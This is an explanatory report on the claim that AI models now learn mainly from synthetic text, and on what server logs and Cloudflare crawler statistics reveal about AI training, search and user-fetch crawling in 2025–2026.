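# Web scraping for AI training and the claim that models now learn mainly from other models: what server logs and crawl data show

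## The claim, and how web text reaches a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write by predicting text. The largest are trained on trillions of tokens, units of text that are on average a little shorter than an English word. For years, most of that text came from the public web. Automated programs called crawlers requested pages in bulk, and developers cleaned up the copies and trained models on them.

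Since about 2025, some people have claimed instead that models now learn mainly from text that other models wrote, so scraping the public web no longer matters much. Publishers have a financial stake in whether this is true, since a site can sell access to its pages only while AI companies want them.

### Who makes the claim

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and owns the AI company xAI, gave the best-known version of the claim in an interview streamed on X in January 2025. He said that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training" and that this had happened "basically last year" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*). A month earlier, Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, had spoken of "peak data" and predicted that the shortage would force developers to change how they build models, according to Nairametrics'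 *Elon Musk says all human data for AI training exhausted in 2024* (2025).

Musk's statement is narrower than the claims people use it to support. He said that human text had run out and that developers would turn next to synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model. He did not say how much of a model's training text is synthetic. Developers can run out of new human text and still train mostly on human text, because they can reuse the same documents for each new model. Rogelberg supported him with the example of AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that learned from 100 million generated examples, but AlphaGeometry is a specialised geometry solver, so it is weak evidence of what chatbots are trained on.

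The figure cited for the claim is 75%, usually attributed to Gartner, a firm that sells research and advice to corporate technology chiefs. Dataversity's *When Real Data Runs Dry* reports it as a Gartner prediction that 75% of the data used in AI projects will be synthetic by 2026. Other retellings say 75% of AI training data, but both versions are forecasts, not measurements.

Gartner's original forecast seems to have been about how many businesses would make synthetic data. Perri (2024), in *3 Bold and Actionable Predictions for the Future of GenAI*, predicted for Gartner that 75% of businesses would use generative AI to create synthetic customer data by 2026, up from less than 5% in 2023. IBM's *Synthetic data generation*, a guide for companies, gives the forecast in the same form and cites Gartner's article in a footnote. A bank that generates only one table of invented customers to test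 its software would count as much as any other firm in the 75%. Gartner (2025) has since rewritten the article under the same title, replacing the synthetic-data forecast with predictions about AI agents and multimodal systems.

The retellings probably combined this forecast with older ones that do measure amounts of data. Gartner's *Is Synthetic Data the Future of AI?* (2022) estimated that synthetic data would "completely overshadow real data in AI models" by 2030, and Gartner (2023) predicted that 60% of data for AI would be synthetic by 2024, up from 1% in 2021. Both forecasts cover all kinds of AI. The 2022 examples, banks simulating markets and retailers building cashierless shops, don't involve language models. In the year the 75% was forecast for, Gartner described language models as typically trained on "web-scraped" data along with books, code repositories and research papers. Gartner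 (2026) did expect later models to learn increasingly from the output of earlier ones, mostly because AI text is accumulating in those same sources.

A more serious argument comes from Pierre-Carl Langlais, who builds training data at Pleias, a Paris startup that trains language models and publishes open datasets. He was already speaking of a "synthetic turn" in December 2025, in his slides *Rethinking AI infrastructure after the synthetic turn* (Langlais, 2025). An apparent early draft of *Synthetic pretraining* (2026), an essay on his blog, Vintage Data, opens with the statement that "LLM training is switching to synthetic". The later copy lacks those words.

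Langlais notes that developers have long used generated text in the late stages of training because they had too few samples of instructions and conversations. He argues that they now use it from the start, in amounts approaching a trillion tokens. The main reason he gives is that raw web text teaches some things badly. He cites experiments by the researcher Zeyuan Allen-Zhu in which every model architecture failed at simple two-step reasoning (combining a fact about one person with a fact about another), even in models with 8 billion parameters after a trillion tokens of training. A developer who writes the training text can spell out the pattern and check early whether the model has learned it. Models also seem to remember facts better when the training text states them in many different wordings, and a model can generate these at low cost.

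This is informed testimony about open research, but it is weaker on the big closed laboratories. Vintage Data describes their current models' use of a significant amount of synthetic data only as "confirmed, tacitly suggested or rumored", and a significant amount may be less than most. Langlais also has a stake in the claim, since Pleias makes its own synthetic dataset, SYNTH. To his credit, he includes history that counts against the claim. Microsoft trained a small model, Phi-1.5, entirely on synthetic text in 2023, and an open project called Cosmo-1B imitated it, but both teams then retreated from that approach. Microsoft's next version mixed good web text with synthetic additions.

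By the autumn of 2026, the claim appeared without most of its earlier qualifications. Huxiu's *当“AI饲料”，我都被AI嫌弃了？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site whose title asks whether AI now rejects the author even as "AI feed", puts the industry's training mix at 10–30% human data, with the rest made by AI for AI. It predicts that companies will not need to collect human data at all once the quality of synthetic data is stable.

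### From a web page to a training set

A crawler first requests a page from a website's server. The server sends the page and adds a line to its log with the time, the crawler's IP address, the page requested, the result and the crawler's user agent. The user agent is a name that the crawler supplies, and it can be false.

AI companies request web pages for different purposes. Training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, collect text for training models, according to their operators. Search crawlers build an index that lets a chatbot find and link to pages. A user fetch retrieves a page in response to a person's request, such as a question to a chatbot about a particular article. A rise in a site's total AI requests could therefore come entirely from people asking chatbots questions, without any increase in declared training crawls.

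Some crawlers are mixed-purpose. The same Googlebot request can serve both Google's search engine and its AI products, and a site's operators cannot tell from the server log how Google will use the page.

Site owners use robots.txt, a plain text file, to list which parts of a site each named crawler may visit. A newspaper can disallow GPTBot there and still allow a search crawler. But if it disallows a crawler that collects pages for both search and AI training, it also loses its place in search results. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, so a site owner who wants to enforce these rules has to set up the server to refuse their requests.

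The fetched page then goes into an archive. Large AI companies keep their own, but the most widely used one belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that crawls the web repeatedly and publishes the results for anyone to download. Developers have historically built their pre-training collections almost entirely from Common Crawl's snapshots, according to Hugging Face's *FinePDFs*, which describes an attempt to add PDF documents to these collections. Court files unsealed in September 2026 in the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft show that one dataset derived from Common Crawl held over two million documents from nytimes.com alone, Huxiu reported.

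Archives make server logs a less reliable record of training use. A site's log shows one visit from Common Crawl's crawler, but any number of developers can then train on the copy without sending the site a request. Blocking every crawler today also does not affect the pages they copied in earlier years.

Most of what a crawler brings back never reaches a model. Raw pages are full of menus, advertisements and code, and the same press release may sit on a thousand sites. Hugging Face lists the steps for PDFs, and the steps for ordinary web pages are much the same:

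- throw out corrupt files and strip the boilerplate;
- identify the language;
- delete exact duplicates;
- have a small model score each document, and drop the poor ones;
- delete near-duplicates.

Near-duplicates are hard to find because comparing every document with every other would take far too long. The usual method, MinHash, splits each document into short overlapping runs of words, uses a hash function to turn each run into a number, and keeps only the smallest number. It repeats this with many different hash functions, which gives each document a short list of numbers. For any one function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals the number of distinct runs found in both divided by the number found in either. The share of matching numbers in two documents' lists therefore estimates how much the documents overlap.

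Because of this filtering, the share of machine-written text in the training set can be higher or lower than its share of the crawled web. A quality filter may remove machine-made spam, or it may keep smooth machine prose and discard a clumsy forum post that a person wrote.

The remaining text goes into pre-training, the first and largest stage. The model predicts each next token in the text, and the training program adjusts it slightly toward the right answer each time. *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), a set of lecture slides, estimates that a leading model needs around 10 trillion tokens. Post-training follows and shapes how the model behaves. Developers show it good answers to imitate and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. Many developers now also have a "mid-training" stage in between, which uses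 carefully chosen or rewritten text, and Vintage Data argues that the borders between the stages are dissolving. This makes the share of synthetic text in pre-training hard to measure, because it depends on where a developer says pre-training ends.

### Where model-written text gets in

Some AI-written text enters training sets by accident. People publish text that a chatbot wrote, a crawler collects it, and if it passes the filters it becomes training data that the developer didn't choose and may not know about. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that one in ten of 10,000 web pages collected in July 2026 showed signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing.

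Developers also add synthetic data on purpose. An early landmark was Microsoft's small coding model Phi-1 of 2023, which rivalled models ten times its size on a programming test, according to *Synthetic data powering pretraining*. About 6 billion of its 7 billion training tokens came from the web, filtered for textbook quality, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the other billion as textbooks and exercises. Instead of writing text from scratch, a model can also rephrase an existing web page, perhaps as a clean summary or a set of questions and answers. The model then chooses the words but a person usually supplied the content, so whether the result counts as "text from other models" is partly a matter of definition. Some generated material owes little to the web. Vintage Data gives the example of Seed-Prover, a mathematics system whose problem generator produced over 230 million distinct geometry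 problems in about a week.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training text. It might write a hundred attempts at a programming task, of which six pass the tests, and training makes whatever led to those six more likely. This is close to Musk's description of a model that writes an essay and then grades it. The attempts can add up to an enormous number of tokens, but they don't come from another model. The model learns mostly from whether each attempt succeeded, which may be decided by a test suite or a checker that was not trained on web text.

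### Four claims in one

"AI now trains on AI" can therefore mean several things, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. **Most pre-training tokens are synthetic.** To check this you need the developer's recipe, including whether it counts rephrased pages as synthetic.
2. **Most tokens across all stages of training are synthetic.** Here the model's own attempts in reinforcement learning count too, and few developers publish how many there were.
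3. **The web itself is now mostly machine-written.** This one needs a sample of pages and an AI-text detector, a classifier that estimates whether a model wrote a passage. The answer will depend on whether the sample covers all the pages that exist or only those published lately.
4. **AI companies have less need to crawl.** Server logs bear on this one, provided they separate training crawlers from search crawlers and user fetches.

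People easily confuse these statements, so a hypothetical example may help. A model might have 10 trillion tokens of pre-training text, 3 trillion of them synthetic, and then write 8 trillion tokens of its own attempts during reinforcement learning. Synthetic text makes up 30% of pre-training, so the first statement is false for this model. Across all stages it makes up 11 trillion of 18 trillion tokens, or 61%, so the second is true. Neither figure depends on how much of the web is machine-written, because the developer could have generated all 11 trillion synthetic tokens in-house.

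If 6 of the 10 trillion pre-training tokens were instead synthetic, all rephrased from crawled pages, the first statement would become true, but every one of those tokens would still have started from a page that somebody had to fetch. Whether the company then crawls less depends on factors the percentage doesn't measure, such as how many times it can rewrite one page before the model stops improving, and how much its chatbot needs to know about recent events. A company could even stop collecting training text and still send more requests than before, if enough of its users ask questions that require fetching a current page.

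## What a server log records about a crawler

Website owners can check some of this for themselves in their server logs. An invented line for a visit by OpenAI's GPTBot might look like this:

```
192.0.2.44 - - [14/Nov/2026:03:12:07 +0000] "GET /recipes/lentil-soup HTTP/1.1" 200 48213 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko); compatible; GPTBot/1.4"
```

Many web servers write their logs in roughly this format. From left to right, the fields are:

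- `192.0.2.44`: the IP address that sent the request.
- `- -`: two places for the name of a logged-in visitor, both empty here.
- `14/Nov/2026:03:12:07 +0000`: the date and time, to the second.
- `GET /recipes/lentil-soup HTTP/1.1`: the request itself, which asks for a copy of one page and gives the protocol version.
- `200`: the status code, meaning that the server sent the page. A 301 redirects the visitor to another address, a 304 means the page has not changed since the last visit, a 403 is a refusal, and a 404 means there is no such page.
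- `48213`: the number of bytes the server sent.
- `"-"`: the referrer, which is the page whose link the visitor followed. Crawlers usually leave it blank. For human visitors it can show that someone arrived from ChatGPT.
- The rest is the user agent.

The user agent opens with "Mozilla/5.0" because programs have long copied the format browsers use to identify themselves. Only "GPTBot/1.4" identifies the crawler. OpenAI publishes the full string, which ends with a link to a page about GPTBot, and warns that the version number may change. A script that searched for exactly "GPTBot/1.4" would miss the crawler once it moved to version 1.5. Google's *Changelog* records that the company changed the user agent of its NotebookLM fetcher to Google-GeminiNotebook in July 2026, so a count that still used the old name could have shown a false drop.

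The status code matters because a crawler can request a page without receiving it. SEOmator, which sells search-optimisation tools, found in its *Crawl Waste Report 2026* that only 45.9% of crawler requests returned a 200, the code for success. The report used 28 days of data from Cloudflare, which sells bot blocking and whose network sits between many websites and their visitors. Some of the other requests may have returned a 304, which means the page hadn't changed since the crawler last fetched it, so they weren't necessarily all failures.

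A site's own log can also miss visits, because a network such as Cloudflare may answer a request from a stored copy of the page without passing it to the site's server. The network has its own records, but it may keep them only briefly. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, studied Glasp, their company's site of YouTube summaries, using Cloudflare's counts of requests by page, user agent, network and status. Cloudflare keeps these counts for about a week, so the researchers had to copy them every day. They collected the first three days of their four-week study in one late run and could not rule out that it lost rows. Lost rows can look like a drop in crawler visits.

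### Checking who sent the request

Anyone can paste GPTBot's user agent into a script. The IP address is much harder to fake, because the server sends the page to that address and a visitor who gave a false one would not receive it. Site owners therefore check the user agent against the IP address.

The simplest check is to compare the logged address with lists that the operators publish. OpenAI has a separate list for each of its crawlers, and Anthropic has one for its own. The lists usually give ranges of addresses. For example, the range 192.0.2.0/24 covers the 256 addresses from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255, so the invented line above would pass if OpenAI listed that range for GPTBot.

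Google also describes a check with two lookups in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. The site owner first looks up the host name for an address in the log. For 66.249.66.1, that name begins with "crawl-66-249-66-1" and ends in googlebot.com. The owner then looks up the name, which should lead back to 66.249.66.1. The second lookup is meant to catch impostors, because whoever controls an IP address can attach any name to it, including one that ends in googlebot.com, but only Google decides which addresses googlebot.com names lead to.

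A request from a Google address may not be for Google's own use, because Google's lists include addresses used by its cloud customers' applications, such as a website that fetches news feeds when its users ask for them. The address also doesn't always distinguish one Google crawler from another. According to Google, Googlebot and GoogleOther, a general-purpose crawler that its product teams share, use the same published ranges, so a site has to rely on the user agent to tell them apart.

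A newer method, Web Bot Auth, identifies a program by a cryptographic signature instead of its address. The program signs a request with the operator's private key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key, which the operator publishes. Someone who copies the user agent can't produce a valid signature without the private key. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that the company is testing this with some AI agents, signs only some of their requests, and wants sites to keep using the older checks. So far the test does little to help anyone count training crawlers. An ordinary log line also has no field for the signature, so the site must check it around the time of the visit, although it can check an address months later if it saved the operator's address list from that time.

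False names can make the count of a crawler's visits too high or too low. Suppose a month's log has 10,000 lines naming GPTBot, and 3,000 of them came from addresses OpenAI doesn't list. Somebody else almost certainly sent those 3,000, so the raw count overstates GPTBot's visits by 43%. But an AI company's crawler may also have visited under the name of an ordinary browser, and the site's owner can't use any published list to find those requests. PPC Land, a trade news site for online advertising, reports that Cloudflare stopped treating the AI search company Perplexity as a verified bot operator in 2025, after documenting undeclared crawlers that used a generic browser's user agent.

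Network-wide statistics can also misidentify crawlers. Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot* counted AI crawlers by matching a list of names against the user agents in requests. On its own, this method counts bots that falsely use those names and misses AI crawlers that hide their identity. Cloudflare's *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era* accurately describes its AI figures as shares of "self-identified" bot traffic.

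Counting only verified requests is stricter, but it can exclude genuine visits. Watanabe and Nakayashiki required both a matching name and Cloudflare's verification. In four weeks they found no verified requests from Perplexity-User, the program that fetches pages for Perplexity's users. Perhaps no Perplexity user needed a page from Glasp, or perhaps real requests came in but failed verification because of Cloudflare's decision in 2025.

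### Working out what the request was for

Nothing in the log line gives the reason for the visit. To call GPTBot a training crawler, an analyst has to look up the name in OpenAI's documentation and believe what it says. In late 2026 the main operators described their programs like this:

| Company | Training | Search | User fetches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
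| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent, which also indexes content for products | Meta-WebIndexer | Meta-ExternalFetcher |
| Google | No crawler of its own | Googlebot | Google-Agent and others |

The columns overlap. OpenAI says it may use the results of one crawl for both search and training if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, so a single visit under either name might serve both purposes. Meta gives two uses for Meta-ExternalAgent, "training foundation AI models or improving products by indexing content directly", which makes it a mixed-purpose crawler. Meta's user-fetch program also supports "evaluating and improving agentic AI capabilities", so even a user fetch may not be purely for the user.

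Google's crawls are the hardest to interpret. Googlebot collects pages for Google Search, but Google says it may reuse crawled data to avoid repeat visits. A site can refuse to let its pages help train future versions of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, by disallowing Google-Extended in its robots.txt file. Google-Extended has no user agent of its own, and Google's existing crawlers do the fetching, so any log line with that user agent is fake. Googlebot's visits look the same whether or not the site has refused Gemini training, because the refusal takes effect after the crawl.

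On October 30, 2026, Anthropic began to recognise a general "no AI training" signal that website owners can set without naming a particular crawler. The same day, Google added a note to its documentation that it intends to support the signal too. For a mixed-purpose crawler, such a signal controls what the company may do with a page after collecting it, and more crawling may soon work this way.

Operators can also change a program's description without changing its name. On December 9, 2025, OpenAI removed the wording about training from its description of OAI-SearchBot and broadened the description of ChatGPT-User, according to PPC Land. An analyst who reclassified OAI-SearchBot on that date would have produced a jump in one category even with no increase in requests. Operators sometimes publish descriptions only after the programs are in use. In November 2026, Google documented a dozen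 user agents that it called existing, high-volume clients, which site owners had been asking about.

Companies that publish crawler statistics look up each crawler's purpose in the same way, for thousands of sites at once. Cloudflare's *A deeper look at AI crawlers* (2025) sorted crawlers into training, search, user action and "undeclared", the last for crawlers whose purpose neither the operator nor other industry sources had explained. Cloudflare Radar, the company's public statistics site, describes Claude-SearchBot in nearly the same words as Anthropic's help page and links to that page. Cloudflare can verify that a request came from Anthropic, but it relies on Anthropic's description of the bot's purpose.

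Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) introduced three categories of traffic that site owners can control: search, training, and "agent", which covers automated visits made in real time. Mixed-purpose crawlers don't fit any one of these categories. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* attributed 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 to training and more than 36% to mixed-purpose crawlers. The share that could feed training is therefore between 52% and about 88%, depending on how many of the mixed-purpose requests are included.

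### Requests, pages and new text

Even if an analyst has verified the crawler and accepts its stated purpose, the number of requests is a poor measure of how much text it collected.

A web page is usually many files. Google reports that the median mobile page has more than 60 files to load and a total size of 2.3 megabytes. A crawler that loads the page as a browser would may request all of them, while another requests only the HTML file, which usually holds the text. If the lentil soup page were typical, both crawlers would get the same recipe, but the first would make over 60 requests and download 2.3 megabytes, while the second would make one request and download 48 kilobytes. Some statistics, including Cloudflare's crawl-to-refer ratio, therefore count only HTML requests. That ratio compares the pages a company's crawlers request with the visits its services send back.

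Crawlers also return to pages they already have. Google says it may revisit a news site's homepage every few minutes and wait a month before revisiting a page that hasn't changed for years. At one visit every five minutes, a single homepage would account for 8,640 requests in 30 days. Even counting distinct web addresses can exaggerate the amount of text. Google points out that an online calendar can generate an address for every month up to the year 9999. Most of those pages will be empty.

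Suppose a site has 50,000 pages and its log shows 1,000,000 requests from one training crawler in a month, an average of 20 per page. The crawler can have collected at most 50,000 distinct pages, plus new versions of any pages the site revised. If 400,000 of the requests were for images and scripts and another 100,000 ended in errors or redirects, that leaves 500,000 successful requests for HTML, or ten per page.

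The following month, the crawler already has all 50,000 pages. Suppose the site publishes 1,000 new pages and revises 2,000 old ones once each, while the crawler's requests double to 2,000,000. A chart of AI crawling on this site would show 100% growth, even though the number of pages with anything new to collect would have fallen from 50,000 to 3,000.

A crawler that knew which pages had changed could have collected all 3,000 new and revised pages with 3,000 requests, 99.7% fewer than in the first month. So a decline in requests is weak evidence that an AI company has lost interest in a site's text, unless the number of distinct new pages it collects has also fallen.

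Repeat visits seem to be common. Cloudflare said that more than 50% of AI crawlers' traffic goes to re-fetching unchanged pages, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Cloudflare was testing a signal to reduce such visits at the time, so it had a reason to draw attention to them. Researchers from Cloudflare and ETH Zurich also wrote that AI crawlers request an unusually high share of distinct addresses, and cited Common Crawl's public statistics, where the share is above 90%, as PPC Land reported. Both findings can be true because Common Crawl's figure describes variety within a single crawl. A crawler that visits a million different pages in October and the same million in November makes no repeat visits within either month. Common Crawl may also crawl differently from an AI company's own crawler.

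### After the page leaves the server

The log line is complete once the server has sent the page, so it doesn't record what OpenAI does with the soup recipe afterward. When OpenAI announced GPTBot, it said it would filter the crawled pages to remove paywalled sources, sources known to gather personal information, and text that broke its policies, according to PPC Land. The invented line would be the same whether a filter removed the recipe, several successive models trained on it, or a model turned it into questions and answers and the developer discarded the original. Anthropic's wording also leaves the later use open, since it says ClaudeBot collects content that "could potentially contribute" to training.

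*Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) summarises a 2024 meeting of AI companies, publishers and engineers convened by the Internet Architecture Board, which considers the internet's long-term technical direction. Participants complained most often that nobody could monitor whether AI companies followed publishers' stated preferences. In August 2026, Lee announced in *Say it once* that Cloudflare would require operators of mixed-purpose crawlers to show site owners the address of each page they had made available for training. Operators must meet this and three other conditions to keep access to sites that disallow training. PPC Land noted that no major operator offered such a report at the time. Even a full report would cover the pages a company could have used, and the company might have filtered out most of them.

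A site's text may have been used for training even if no training crawlers appear in its log. Nottingham and Krishnan note that many AI models use pages that somebody else crawled, and the text may also have come from a copy on another site.

Synthetic data further weakens the connection between server logs and training, because a developer can generate more text without fetching any pages. A company might train a model on 100 billion tokens of crawled text, then have an AI system rewrite every page nine times and train its next model on the originals and rewrites together. The training set would grow to a trillion tokens, 90% of them synthetic, without adding any lines to the websites' logs.

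## Crawler traffic measured across large networks

It takes records from many sites, not just one, to show whether AI companies are crawling the web as a whole more or less. The most widely quoted records come from Cloudflare, which says more than 20% of the web sits behind its network. Cloudflare sells bot blocking, so it benefits when publishers worry about crawling.

Cloudflare publishes most of its crawler data as shares, which are easy to misread. If search crawlers double their requests, training's share falls even if training crawlers make as many requests as before. Changes in the number of requests are better evidence for judging the claim that AI companies no longer need the web.

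### Growth in requests

Cloudflare's clearest growth figures are in *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025), which counts requests from AI and search crawlers to a fixed set of customers so that new customers don't inflate the totals. Crawling in April 2025 was 32% higher than in May 2024, the first full month with comparable data. Year-on-year growth was 24% in June and 4% in July.

Individual crawlers changed far more than the total did. GPTBot's share of this traffic rose from 4.7% in July 2024 to 11.7% in July 2025. If the shares and the 4% growth cover the same sites, GPTBot made about 2.6 times as many requests in the second month as in the first (11.7 × 1.04 ÷ 4.7). By the same calculation, requests from Meta's main crawler grew almost ninefold, while those from Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, fell by 82%. Combined requests from the eight largest crawlers that Cloudflare classes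 as AI-only grew by about 12%, as their share rose from 37.8% to 40.7%.

Crawler traffic remained uneven in the second half of 2025. GPTBot's traffic peaked that year at up to 15 times its January level, according to TelcoNews Australia's account of a Cloudflare report. ClaudeBot's crawling doubled in the first half of the year, then gradually declined.

The nearest equivalent for 2026 is a Cloudflare Radar index reported in *AI Bot Traffic by Country* (Elbeyoglu, 2026), whose author runs the search-optimisation company SEOmator. The index, which sets the busiest week of the year at 1.00, rose from about 0.65 in February to 0.78 in July and peaked in the week of September 28. Total requests from AI bots, here including Googlebot and Bingbot, therefore grew by about 20% from February to July and 54% from February to the peak.

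This is weaker evidence than the 2025 figures. Elbeyoglu doesn't mention a fixed set of customers, so Cloudflare's growth may account for some of the rise. From the week of September 21, the figures for Germany, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Brazil and Belgium became almost identical. Elbeyoglu thinks one large source of traffic now outweighs everything else in those six markets and probably caused part of the late-September jump.

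It is also unclear how well Radar screens out impostors. Elbeyoglu says this dataset identifies bots by user agent, whereas TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) describes the same data as verified against operators' IP addresses. TechnologyChecker, which tracks the software that websites run on, also cites the bot-defence firm HUMAN, which found that 5.7% of requests naming one of 16 AI crawlers were fake, as were 16.7% of those naming ChatGPT-User. Fakes on that scale would barely change the totals, but they could distort the small category of user fetches.

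### Why training was both 79% and 22% of crawling

Cloudflare reported that training made up 79% of AI crawling in July 2025. For June 2026 it reported 52%, which it described as "up from 22% in Spring 2025". By these figures, training's share seems to have more than tripled within a few months of 2025 and then fallen by a third.

Chowdhury (2026) points out in *terms.txt* that the two reports use different bases. The 2025 figure covers just AI-only crawlers. The later base also includes mixed-purpose crawlers, mainly Googlebot and Bingbot, which make so many requests that every other crawler's share shrinks.

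In TechnologyChecker's original pull of Cloudflare Radar data for July 2025, training accounted for 35.74% of requests, search for 7.79% and mixed-purpose crawlers for 54.61%. Excluding mixed-purpose crawlers leaves 45.39% of requests. Training makes up 79% of that remainder (35.74 ÷ 45.39) and search makes up 17%, which matches the shares Cloudflare published at the time.

Cloudflare's 22% figure is harder to reproduce because Cloudflare doesn't say which weeks "Spring 2025" covers. TechnologyChecker got 28.7% for the second quarter of 2025, and 32.6% when it ran the query again later, so the rise to 52% may have been smaller than Cloudflare's comparison suggests. Some of the rise also happened because Googlebot's share of AI-bot requests fell from 57.2% to 27.5% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *AI Adoption Trends Q3 2026* (2026). A drop that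 large can raise training's share a lot without a matching increase in training crawls.

In the third quarter of 2026, training made up 47.62% of requests and mixed-purpose crawlers 38.86%. By the same calculation, training was 47.62 ÷ 61.14, or about 78%, of requests with a single or undeclared purpose. Cloudflare relabelled its data between July 2025 and that quarter, so the similarity to July 2025's 79% does not show that training's share stayed the same.

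### The relabelling

On September 3, 2026, Cloudflare Radar classified 40.15% of August's crawler requests as training and 16.45% as search. When TechnologyChecker ran the same query on October 1, it got 48.25% and 8.35%. The two shares added up to 56.60% both times, and the other categories hadn't changed. August was already over, so the crawlers can't have caused the difference. Cloudflare must have reclassified about eight points of August's requests from search to training. TechnologyChecker found similar shifts in every earlier period it checked.

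Most of the detail comes from TechnologyChecker's dated queries, but SEOmator's figures changed in the same way. *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (Elbeyoglu, 2026) gives training's share for July 2026 as 50.6%, but SEOmator first published it as 44.7% in August. TechnologyChecker also found an earlier relabelling that lowered training's share. For the 28 days to June 22, its queries returned 52.3% in June, 45.94% on August 1 and 51.19% on October 1.

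Neither firm identifies the crawlers that Cloudflare relabeled, so it's hard to judge which labels are better. Training's share of requests fell under both. Leaving out mixed-purpose crawlers, it fell from 76% in August 2025 to 64% in August 2026 under the old labels, and from 92% to 77% under the new ones.

### Training and search crawling during 2026

The table shows how the figures changed over 2026 under the new labels. TechnologyChecker pulled the data up to August on October 1, and Elbeyoglu pulled the later data on December 1. The last column repeats the calculation without mixed-purpose crawlers.

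| Month | Training | Mixed-purpose | Search | User fetches | Training, without mixed-purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 43.9% | 50.9% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 89% |
| June | 52.7% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 2.6% | 86% |
| August | 48.3% | 37.0% | 8.4% | 4.8% | 77% |
| September | 43.6% | 40.1% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 73% |
| October | 43.1% | 38.8% | 11.5% | 5.1% | 70% |
| November | 41.5% | 42.3% | 11.6% | 3.6% | 72% |

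Training's share peaked in June and then fell every month, while search more than quadrupled over the year. Cloudflare's stricter blocking defaults for new sites, in force since September 15, may have added to the fall, but the fall began well before that date. The most recent user-fetch figures may still change. Elbeyoglu's October figure rose from 3.9% on November 10 to 5.1% three weeks later.

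Multiplying Elbeyoglu's index by the shares shows roughly how many requests there were of each kind. In this table, 100 is all AI-bot requests in the busiest week. The last column applies October's shares, as they stood on November 10, to that week.

| | February | July | Peak week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All AI bots | 65 | 78 | 100 |
| Training | 30 | 40 | 44 |
| Mixed-purpose | 31 | 31 | 39 |
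| Search | 2.2 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| User fetches | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Training crawlers made about a third more requests in July than in February. If the late-September jump in the six markets was ordinary crawling, training requests grew by about another 10% after July. If the jump came entirely from the unexplained source and total crawling otherwise stayed at July's level, training requests fell by about 14%. Search requests at least doubled under either assumption.

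GPTBot's decline is clearer. Its share fell from 12.7% in February to 5.5% in October. Because no week's total was above 100, its requests fell by at least a third, from about 8.3 on this scale to at most 5.5. OpenAI's search crawler grew over the same months, and its crawls can also serve training, so OpenAI may be collecting as much training text as before. OpenAI's three named crawlers together went from about 10.7 in February to at most 11.3 in October, so its total crawling grew little, if at all.

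### The crawl-to-refer ratio

Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights* reports Cloudflare's best-known crawler statistic, the crawl-to-refer ratio, which divides the number of HTML pages a company's crawlers request by the number of HTML page visits that begin with a click on one of its services. A ratio of 500 means that the crawlers requested 500 pages for each such visit.

Cloudflare added the ratio to Radar in July 2025. The 2025 figures below are the ones it published that summer, and the 2026 figures are from data Elbeyoglu pulled in December.

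| Company | Jan 2025 | Jul 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jul 2026 | Nov 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 286,930 | 38,066 | 47,778 | 1,913 | 486 |
| OpenAI | 1,217 | 1,091 | 1,308 | 255 | 1,493 |
| Perplexity | 55 | 195 | 111 | 295 | 4,512 |
| Microsoft | 39 | 41 | 35 | 35 | 37 |
| Google | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

Google's ratio of crawls to referrals is low because its search engine sends sites so many visitors. A company that crawls mainly for training will have a high ratio, since training crawls don't bring visitors.

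Anthropic's ratio of crawls to referrals fell mostly because the company sent websites more visitors, rather than because it crawled less. In 2025 Cloudflare linked the improvement to Claude's web search, which Anthropic launched for paying US users in March and for everyone by May. Between January and November 2026 the ratio fell 98-fold, while ClaudeBot's share of AI-bot requests stayed at about 12%. Over the same months claude.ai's share of the referrals that Cloudflare Radar counts rose about a hundredfold, from 0.004% to 0.431%. Anthropic told Dataconomy (2025) that it couldn't confirm Cloudflare's ratio and that referral traffic from its web search feature was growing rapidly.

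Perplexity's crawl-to-referral ratio rose because PerplexityBot's share of AI-bot requests grew about ninefold from January to November 2026, while perplexity.ai's share of referrals fell to about a third of its January level.

The jump in OpenAI's ratio of crawls to referrals in the autumn of 2026 seems to be largely a measurement problem. Cloudflare counts a referral only if the visitor's request includes a referrer. ChatGPT adds a tag to its links, so a site can recognise visitors from ChatGPT without a referrer. On SEOmator's own site, 656 of 1,308 tagged visits in September also carried a ChatGPT referrer, but in November only 1 of 1,241 did. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) found that visits from ChatGPT to the site rose by 48% from September to October, while ChatGPT's share of referrals on Cloudflare Radar collapsed. The visit data come from one website with an unusual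 audience, but the timing matches the jump in OpenAI's ratio.

Links opened from an app often lack a referrer too, which makes any company with a popular app look worse than it is.

The ratio also depends on which sites are sampled. In the first week of August 2025, Anthropic's was nearly 50,000 across all of Cloudflare's customers, 8,800 for computer and electronics sites and 2,500 for news sites. A newspaper that quoted the overall ratio in a licensing negotiation would have overstated the imbalance for news sites about twentyfold.

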